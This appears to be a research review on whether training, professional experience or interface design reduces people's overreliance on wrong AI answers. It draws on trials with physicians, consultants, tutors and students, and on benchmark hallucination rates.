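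Still, the test that Stringham and colleagues prefer measures overreliance less directly than the one they criticise. Their participants decided whether they would use the AI before it had produced anything, but people overrely when a plausible answer is on the screen and they have other work to do. Saying that you wouldn't use an AI for statistics is more like a quiz answer or a stated intention, and phishing training improved both of those much more than it improved behaviour. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to receive the lesson or not, give them new questions along with the AI's answers, let them look things up, and count both the wrong answers they accepted and the right ones they rejected.

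### How long does a lesson stay true?

Stringham and colleagues' maths results show that such a lesson can quickly become outdated. GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns and GPT-4o had one, so at least four of the five no longer applied. A user who had learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would have avoided it on several kinds of problem that it mostly got right, so the lesson that reduced overreliance on GPT-3.5 would have caused underreliance on GPT-4o.

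Cabrera and colleagues warned in 2023 that a new version of an AI can violate users' expectations and so lead to new errors. They suggested updating the descriptions with each release. That has since become much harder. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Annual courses and studies that take a year to publish can't keep up with that pace.

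Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it did not answer correctly. The first four figures below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

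| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

The lesson "AI makes something up when it doesn't know" is true of GPT-6.2 Astra more often than not, but almost never true of Gemini 4 Argon. How often it is true can also depend on a model's settings. For Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, it is true 4% of the time.

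A lesson that presented the hallucination rate as the share of all answers that are wrong would mislead people. The overall score on this test is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have similar scores (48 and 46), but Argon answered about 48% of questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Opus 5.5's figures work out at about 65% and 17%. Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly, but around a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with one in 25 for Argon. The questions are deliberately hard, and the shares of wrong answers would be much lower in everyday use.

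A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions. A training course that taught this would now be out of date for the leading models, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best score, answers 79% correctly.

New models don't improve at everything. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of answering questions about code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Users who had learned how the older model behaved would have no reason to look for these omissions, and nothing on the screen would reveal them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is surprisingly bad at working out what the user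 wants, a problem he had thought AI models no longer had. This is one writer's impression, but it suggests that old problems can return, so an organisation shouldn't discard its old lessons too quickly.

Even the error rate to teach in a lesson may be hard to determine. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model, using a different test. A trainer could quote any of these figures to staff, but none of them is the rate at which the AI makes things up in the staff's own work.

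### What is left to teach when errors are rare?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set included only questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. Even so, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

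The average score for those five models fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related questions. They could solve every question given several tries, so their mistakes came from inconsistency rather than inability. Such mistakes are hard to teach because a user who tries an example from the lesson will probably see the AI get it right, and may conclude that the lesson is wrong.

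One pattern does stand out, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But that figure measures only coverage, the share of wrong answers that fit the pattern. If a quarter of the questions were visual and the 73% held for the top five models, those models would get about 9% of the visual questions wrong, an error ratio of only about 0.1. A user who stopped using the AI for visual questions would then give up about ten right answers for each wrong one avoided.

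People can keep using the AI and check its answers themselves. Counting the mugs in a picture takes seconds, and general warnings worked best when people could check the AI's answer at a glance. Teaching people to look at the picture themselves is therefore reasonable, despite the low error ratio, unless they are using AI because they have too many pictures to check.

Rare errors also make the first stage of the method take a lot of work. If a law firm's AI is wrong once in 200 answers, someone has to check 20,000 answers to collect 100 mistakes, and those 100 may have little in common. Developers don't have a full list either. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that still defeat the leading models. Stringham and colleagues point out that if the mistakes are spread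 over dozens of small patterns, users will have too many to remember and each will seldom apply. Teaching only some of the patterns is risky, because the operators in the Berlin experiments became more careful only about the kind of failure they had encountered.

Teaching people how a product responds when it lacks the answer may be more useful. Staff could learn in one sentence that their chatbot nearly always gives an answer anyway, or that it usually replies that it has none. That description applies to every subject, so staff don't have to match questions to patterns, and someone can recheck it whenever the model changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether teaching this makes people accept fewer wrong answers.

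Failure patterns probably remain most useful where people use an AI repeatedly for one narrow job. An insurer whose AI reads the same claim form thousands of times a week can collect the AI's mistakes and see whether they cluster in, say, handwritten dates. If they do, it can teach its staff to check those dates, and repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changes the model. It also has to tell staff when a warning no longer applies, or they will keep retyping dates the AI now reads correctly.

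## Are professionals protected by longer training or by experience?

Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI output, but many experienced people still accept it. Nobody knows how much protection longer AI training gives, because everyone in the main trials with doctors had taken the training. In an experiment that randomly gave some consultants a lesson on using AI, those consultants did worst on a task the AI got wrong.

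### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. The course was about 280 times as long as the lesson on ChatGPT for Estonian students.

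Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. The error-free group also put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed group. Only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest.

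The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether the course helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial had no untrained doctors to compare with. Without the course, the fall might have been much larger, or the same.

We also can't tell from the scores how often doctors accepted the wrong recommendations, because the comparison group got good advice rather than no advice. A doctor who spotted all three planted errors would have had to solve those cases without the AI's help, and so might still have scored lower than the comparison group.

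An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that losing this help could matter a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 AI-trained physicians worked on similar cases, with or without a language model. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raises the score on each case by 27.5 points, losing it on half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, which equals the entire fall in the later trial.

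The close match is partly luck, since the two trials involved different doctors and scores were higher overall in the second. Some doctors in the second trial probably did follow the planted errors. But the trial had no third group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice.

The earlier trial also found that the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. So even after training, doctors did not make full use of good advice, and a course that only made them more suspicious could have led them to use even less of it.

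Its abstract presents the result as evidence of a "critical need for AI education". But the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, not education, so they can't tell whether untrained doctors would have gained as much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no clear benefit from GPT-4 among 50 physicians. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The course in Pakistan may not explain the difference between the trials, because the doctors without AI scored over 30 points lower there, which left far more room for AI to help.

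Answering the question would require a trial that randomly assigned who took the course. But even *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of an addition to training, recruited only physicians already trained in AI.

### Consultants who learned to write better prompts

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned training in a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the experiment is still informative about what people do when a model is wrong.

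In one part of the experiment, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which of the company's three brands to invest in. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write prompts. Good work counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses, so they had more reason to try hard than most participants in laboratory studies.

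Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. A summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives 70.6% and 60.0% for the two groups with AI. The 60.0% is for the consultants who got the overview, since MIT Sloan reports that they did 24 points worse than the group without AI, while those who only had GPT-4 did 13 points worse.

The overview may not have caused the extra drop. If the three groups were about equal in size, a 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But the experiment gives no sign that the overview helped people catch the model's mistake.

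This makes sense because lessons on prompting teach people to get more out of a model, which may also make them rely on it more, as reading about AI did in the 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues. A company can still have good reasons to teach prompting. On a different set of tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster. Many "AI literacy" courses mix lessons on using AI with lessons on doubting it, so more hours of training won't necessarily reduce overreliance.

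### Medical students know some medicine but lack practice

Studying medical students helps separate the effects of book knowledge from those of experience. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 students who hadn't started their main hospital placements answered 25 multiple-choice questions. A third saw no explanation, a third a correct AI-generated explanation, and a third a plausible but misleading one.

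In the trial reported in *Study* (Solan, 2026), students who saw misleading explanations got only 9% of the questions right, compared with 21% for students without explanations and 23% for those with correct ones. In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the one the explanation promoted, so these students chose the AI's wrong answer about 64% of the time.

Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods do more harm than correct guidance does good. But it's strange that students followed misleading explanations so often and gained almost nothing from correct ones. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to an answer. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) with 257 medical students, explanations did improve decisions when the algorithm was right, and worsened them when it was wrong.

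In Teng and colleagues' study, both kinds of explanation raised students' average confidence rating from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This confidence may be as dangerous as the errors, because a student who feels sure has little reason to look something up or ask a supervisor.

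Teng and colleagues want medical schools to teach students to appraise AI output critically, but they didn't test any teaching. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the rankings of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups reported more influence from AI than the remaining students did, so they apparently noticed its influence but didn't reliably know whether it had helped. Since everyone attended the lecture, the study can't show whether more students' rankings would have worsened without it.

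Warnings may do little for students who are already sceptical. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong didn't meaningfully change medical students' diagnoses. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight.

Supervised practice might work better than a lecture. An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discusses a study that followed 372 senior students who used AI for a year while supervised by experienced doctors. Students who used it more later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy tended to score higher for critical thinking. However, all of these measures came from questionnaires, so we don't know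 whether the students caught more AI errors.

### Experienced doctors resist better

The best-known study of experience dates from 2023, when Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

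| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. They also did slightly better when it was right, so they had better discrimination, in signal detection terms, and weren't just readier to reject suggestions. Yet they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These percentages don't predict error rates in a hospital, where wrong suggestions would be much rarer than the study's 12 in 40 and decisions would affect real patients.

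*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern in brain scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so the results for each level of experience depend on very few people.

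A larger study led by Orson Xu, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had nearly 800 people judge skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI was wrong and rose by about 13% when it was right. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than the physicians did. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more.

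Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. This would explain why a short course on AI can't easily replace experience. To reject an AI's wrong diagnosis, a doctor has to know that AI can be wrong and know enough medicine to recognize the error.

Experience may be less useful when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These are omission errors, which Skitka did not significantly reduce among students by explaining automation bias to them. The breast-screening study had too few readers for a precise estimate, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

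### Tutors who were warier but no wiser

Professional experience doesn't always help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". GPT-4 gave them a verdict that was right 80% of the time, and in some rounds it also explained its verdict or highlighted parts of the text.

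Chen and colleagues' overall rates of overreliance, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for online workers, include a round in which participants saw no AI verdict. Averaging only the four rounds with AI gives a better comparison:

| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.40 | 0.41 |
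| c, calculated from these averages | −0.71 | −1.03 |

The tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the online workers because they were less inclined to follow the AI, not because they were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Since the AI was usually right, they rejected about three extra right verdicts for every extra wrong one, and their overall accuracy was lower (71.6% compared with 75.5%).

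These tutors may not have been experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for the online workers. Both groups had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors seem to have been confident enough to overrule the AI because of their job title, without being skilled enough to know when they should.

The rates also exaggerate the AI's influence, because on the examples that GPT-4 got wrong, people made the same mistake more than half the time even when they saw no AI verdict. The AI's wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points among tutors and 26 among online workers.

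Employers therefore can't assume that experienced staff won't over-rely on AI. They would do better to test how accurately staff do the task without AI, since people who can't do it well alone have little basis for correcting the AI.

### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study led by Aalto University that asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about three points higher than the general test-taking population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results. Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

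Nobody randomly assigned the participants to learn about AI, so this finding can't establish whether lessons backfire by making people overconfident. People who are generally sure of themselves may rate their AI literacy highly and also overestimate their test scores. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both read more about it and trust it more. Only an experiment that teaches some people and not others could separate these explanations.

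Overestimating one's score is also different from overreliance. Someone who overestimates their score can still reject more wrong AI answers than someone who doesn't.

Self-reported AI literacy may also be a poor measure of what people can do. The school workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested barely changed how students rated their own knowledge and skills, even though those who attended handled the chatbot better.

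People might benefit more from feedback on their own judgements than from general knowledge about AI. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, one group of physicians did an exercise meant to match their trust to the AI's accuracy. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30% and diagnosed no better than other physicians. The exercise may have failed because it didn't tell them whether they were trusting the AI too much.

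### Do checking habits last?

The trials with doctors, consultants and tutors didn't test people again months later, so they can't show whether a habit of checking AI output survives in ordinary work. Research on other kinds of lessons is mixed. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, notes that the effects of training people to resist false claims usually faded within weeks or months, where researchers measured this at all. But lessons on how to assess claims about medical treatments, taught in schools or through a podcast, still helped a year later. Those lessons taught specific rules for judging evidence, which people may retain better than a general warning, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

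Trattner proposes a model of how people's doubts about an AI change with use. After someone has learned whether n of its outputs were right, and m of them were, the model sets their belief about its reliability as follows:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here κ is the number of outputs that carry as much weight with that person as the original statement about reliability. Suppose a course teaches staff that an AI is right 90% of the time, and κ is 20. After 100 outputs that all seem right, they will believe it is right about 98% of the time. In Trattner's model, people check less as this figure rises, unless the task requires them to check.

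The effect could be worse at work than the formula suggests, because staff often never find out that an output was wrong. An AI that errs 10% of the time could seem almost perfect, and the people who check least would see the fewest errors. Trattner has only simulated the model, so it remains a hypothesis, but it fits the Berlin experiments, where seeing an aid fail made people check it more.

The skill needed for checking may also fade. Trattner describes a randomised experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an exam taken without it than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

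Experienced professionals might lose skill too. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. But if the decline is real, regular use of AI could gradually weaken the skills that help experienced professionals catch its mistakes.

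## Do changes to the AI system or its interface work better than teaching?

Some changes to an AI system or its interface make people accept fewer wrong answers, but nobody has shown that they work better than teaching. Two experiments tested both on the same task, and the design change didn't work better in either.

There are good reasons to expect design changes to work better than teaching. A change to the screen is there every time, so people don't have to remember it as they would a lesson. It also reaches people who skipped the course, and the supplier can update it on the day the model changes. But it only helps if people respond to it sensibly. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen every time and made no detectable difference.

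### Making people decide before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. A common version hides the answer until users have given their own, so they will notice if the AI disagrees. Someone who sees the AI's diagnosis first, for example, may never work out their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of AI advice and explanations, using decisions about nutrition. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports that the forcing designs reduced overreliance but also lowered usability and satisfaction. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted this trade-off because people tend to dislike interfaces that make them work harder.

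Having users make their own decision before they see the AI's advice does not eliminate overreliance. Participants did this in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so much of the overreliance that researchers have measured occurred even though people decided first.

Having people form their own answer before seeing the AI's also suits some work much better than others. A radiologist can note an impression of a scan in seconds, but a lawyer who had already written a motion wouldn't need the AI's draft. For writing tasks, Welzel and Vincent built an interface that shows people how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make people more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tried it, and people can know they are copying text without noticing its errors.

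### When do explanations help?

Explanations often make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even though an explanation should in theory let users follow the AI's reasoning and find the faulty step.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it. In experiments with mazes and a simulated AI, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze alone. Anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. But a fluent paragraph about why a court case supports an argument doesn't make it easier to find out whether the case exists.

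This fits the experiments on general warnings, which worked best when people could check the AI's answer at a glance. It also suggests that "Do explanations work?" is too broad a question. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. When the model instead discussed several possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow wrong advice.

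### Do people check when they can?

Links to sources should make answers easier to check, and they seem to help more than explanations do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors while trying to complete a task. They conclude that sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

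Answers with sources reduced overreliance in a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants clicked on any of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the linked pages were accurate. In real use, a chatbot that gets a fact wrong may link to a page with the same mistake, or to one that doesn't mention the fact.

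Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two documents available at a click. Participants overwhelmingly called the documents their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the documents less when the AI also gave an explanation in words.

In early trials of this experiment, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task from judging the claim to deciding whether to use the AI's verdict, and limited people to five minutes per claim. So when the evidence is short and easy to access, people may judge the claim themselves. That would protect them from the AI's errors but remove much of the reason for using AI.

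People who use a chatbot can usually search the web as well. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent overreliance. In the study, 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how far they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some people checked everything, while others checked nothing. Yazan and colleagues count those who checked everything as underreliant, but under this report's definition they are underreliant only if they then rejected right answers. Otherwise, they may only have lost some time by checking.

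Providing a way to check therefore doesn't get everyone to use it, so teaching may have a role. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't teach anyone, and knowledgeable people may differ in other ways. The researchers also found that people who consulted a second AI were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not, but this too is only a correlation.

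Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, apparently without realising that its tone had influenced them. Teaching can't easily protect people from an influence they don't notice, but a company can change the chatbot's tone for every user at once. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest toning down features that make a chatbot seem human, such as typing indicators. Companies may be reluctant if customers like a friendly chatbot.

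### Telling users that the AI is unsure

A system could also show users when to be careful. This can improve discrimination only if the system shows more uncertainty about its wrong answers than about its right ones, and users respond to the difference.

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with an AI that sometimes used phrases like "I'm not sure, but...". These phrases reduced people's reliance on its wrong answers, though Welzel and Vincent note that the effect depended on the wording. Participants could also search the web, which made them more accurate. But people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it, according to Yazan and colleagues.

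More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Marking uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer didn't increase agreement, but people opened fewer links and did fewer web searches, seemingly because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

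A disclaimer under each answer is among the easiest measures for an organisation to add to a chatbot that serves customers or employees. Bo and colleagues tested one on questions from the US law school admission test and on numerical estimates. They also tried highlighting parts of the answer, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Blanchard and colleagues include this experiment in their review and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined.

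The weak effect of disclaimers isn't surprising, because an identical disclaimer under right and wrong answers doesn't help users tell them apart. It can make people warier of every answer or prompt them to check, but someone asking an airline's chatbot about a reservation wants to sort out the trip, not check the chatbot's work. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots in real use, so most of their evidence comes from laboratory tasks.

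### Models that decline to answer

If a model declines to answer a question it would have got wrong, the user has no wrong answer to accept. The user doesn't have to notice anything, remember a lesson or open a source. But the model will also decline to answer some questions it would have got right.

Artificial Analysis's test of difficult factual questions gives a rough idea of how many right answers users lose when a model declines more questions. Someone who believed every answer and switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Argon, which declined about half the questions, would lose about 17 right answers and avoid about 15 wrong ones per 100 questions, or about one right answer lost for each wrong one avoided. At a similar level of accuracy, the merely cautious user in the worked example on signal detection would lose about two right answers for each wrong one avoided. But this compares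 two different models, not the same model with and without declining, and the test didn't involve any users.

There is little evidence about how people respond to such changes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kaate and colleagues in which an AI played a fictional customer for product research and made up a reply to a question that its data couldn't answer. A statement that no data existed affected whether people used the reply. That is encouraging, but a system that invents an answer is unlikely to add such a statement itself.

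A better model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, also in the review, members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual sources of information. Some of the errors evidently came from the interaction between the users and the models.

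### A traffic light for trained doctors

A trial with physicians in Pakistan produced one of the most encouraging results for design changes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light symbol with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

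Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, produced the ratings. According to the trial's registration, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above this but under 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident.

Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had already trained in using AI, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from that training. The registration required at least 10 hours of it, including practice in evaluating a model's output. The gain is about half the size of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in physicians' scores in the earlier trial, though the model and the doctors were different.

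The trial shows that design can add something to training, but it can't show that design works better, because all the physicians were trained. The design change also included some teaching, since telling physicians how accurate ChatGPT usually is amounts to a brief lesson. Vicente and Matute found some benefit from telling people an AI's error rate. Everyone in the treatment group got both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

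The traffic light may also work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, so the three models were checking for mistakes they might never have made themselves. They would probably be worse at catching errors that a model makes on its own, particularly errors that all three share, and these could get a green light. GPT-5.1 was also rating recommendations that it had generated itself, apart from the planted errors.

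Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. If only one in 50 were wrong, most warnings could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong recommendations, made better use of correct ones, or both.

### Extra information that only made people agree more

Another experiment gives reason to doubt that richer displays help people judge an AI's advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car based on its photos and specifications, such as age and mileage. Each person judged 16 cars, and the AI was right about 12 of them.

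Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photos and from the specifications, an explanation in words, or both. The researchers predicted in advance that each addition would help people follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts | With an explanation | With both |
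|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 56% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| d′, calculated from these shares | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

People who saw everything made more correct decisions than people who saw only the overall verdict, but mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants in all four groups were poor at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, and this hardly changed. They would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict without looking at the car.

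If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, the same display would probably have made their decisions worse. A company that measured only how many decisions were correct would have missed this risk and wrongly concluded that its display helped people judge the AI's advice.

Showing the separate verdicts influenced people only when those verdicts agreed with each other. On those cars, the share of wrong overall verdicts that people overruled fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. But agreement was not a sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. The separate verdicts also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent.

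This choice of cars makes the experiment a hard test. In a real system, conflict between the photos and the specifications might indicate an error, in which case a display that revealed the conflict could be useful. Participants also never found out whether their decisions were correct, so they couldn't learn which signs to trust.

That may explain why the physicians benefited but the car buyers' judgement didn't improve. The traffic light directly indicated whether a particular recommendation was likely to be right, while the additions in the car experiment only described how the AI had produced its output. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that the displays that have improved discrimination in other studies told people how reliable the advice was. But their results also give reason for caution about the green light, because agreement among three models will look like confirmation even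 if they have all learned the same mistake.

### Teaching and design on the same task

The studies of teaching and the studies of interface changes used different tasks, people and error rates, so comparing their results can't show which approach works better. Finding out would require an experiment that tests both on the same task.

Mozannar and colleagues gave participants much the same information in two different ways in the 2023 experiments with blurred road photos and exam questions. Some participants had a lesson beforehand on the patterns that the researchers' software had found. Others had no lesson, but whenever an item fitted a pattern, a note on the screen described the pattern and recommended using or ignoring the AI.

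| Share of final answers that were correct | Road photos | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI and on-screen notes | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, lesson and notes | 79.9% | 73.7% |

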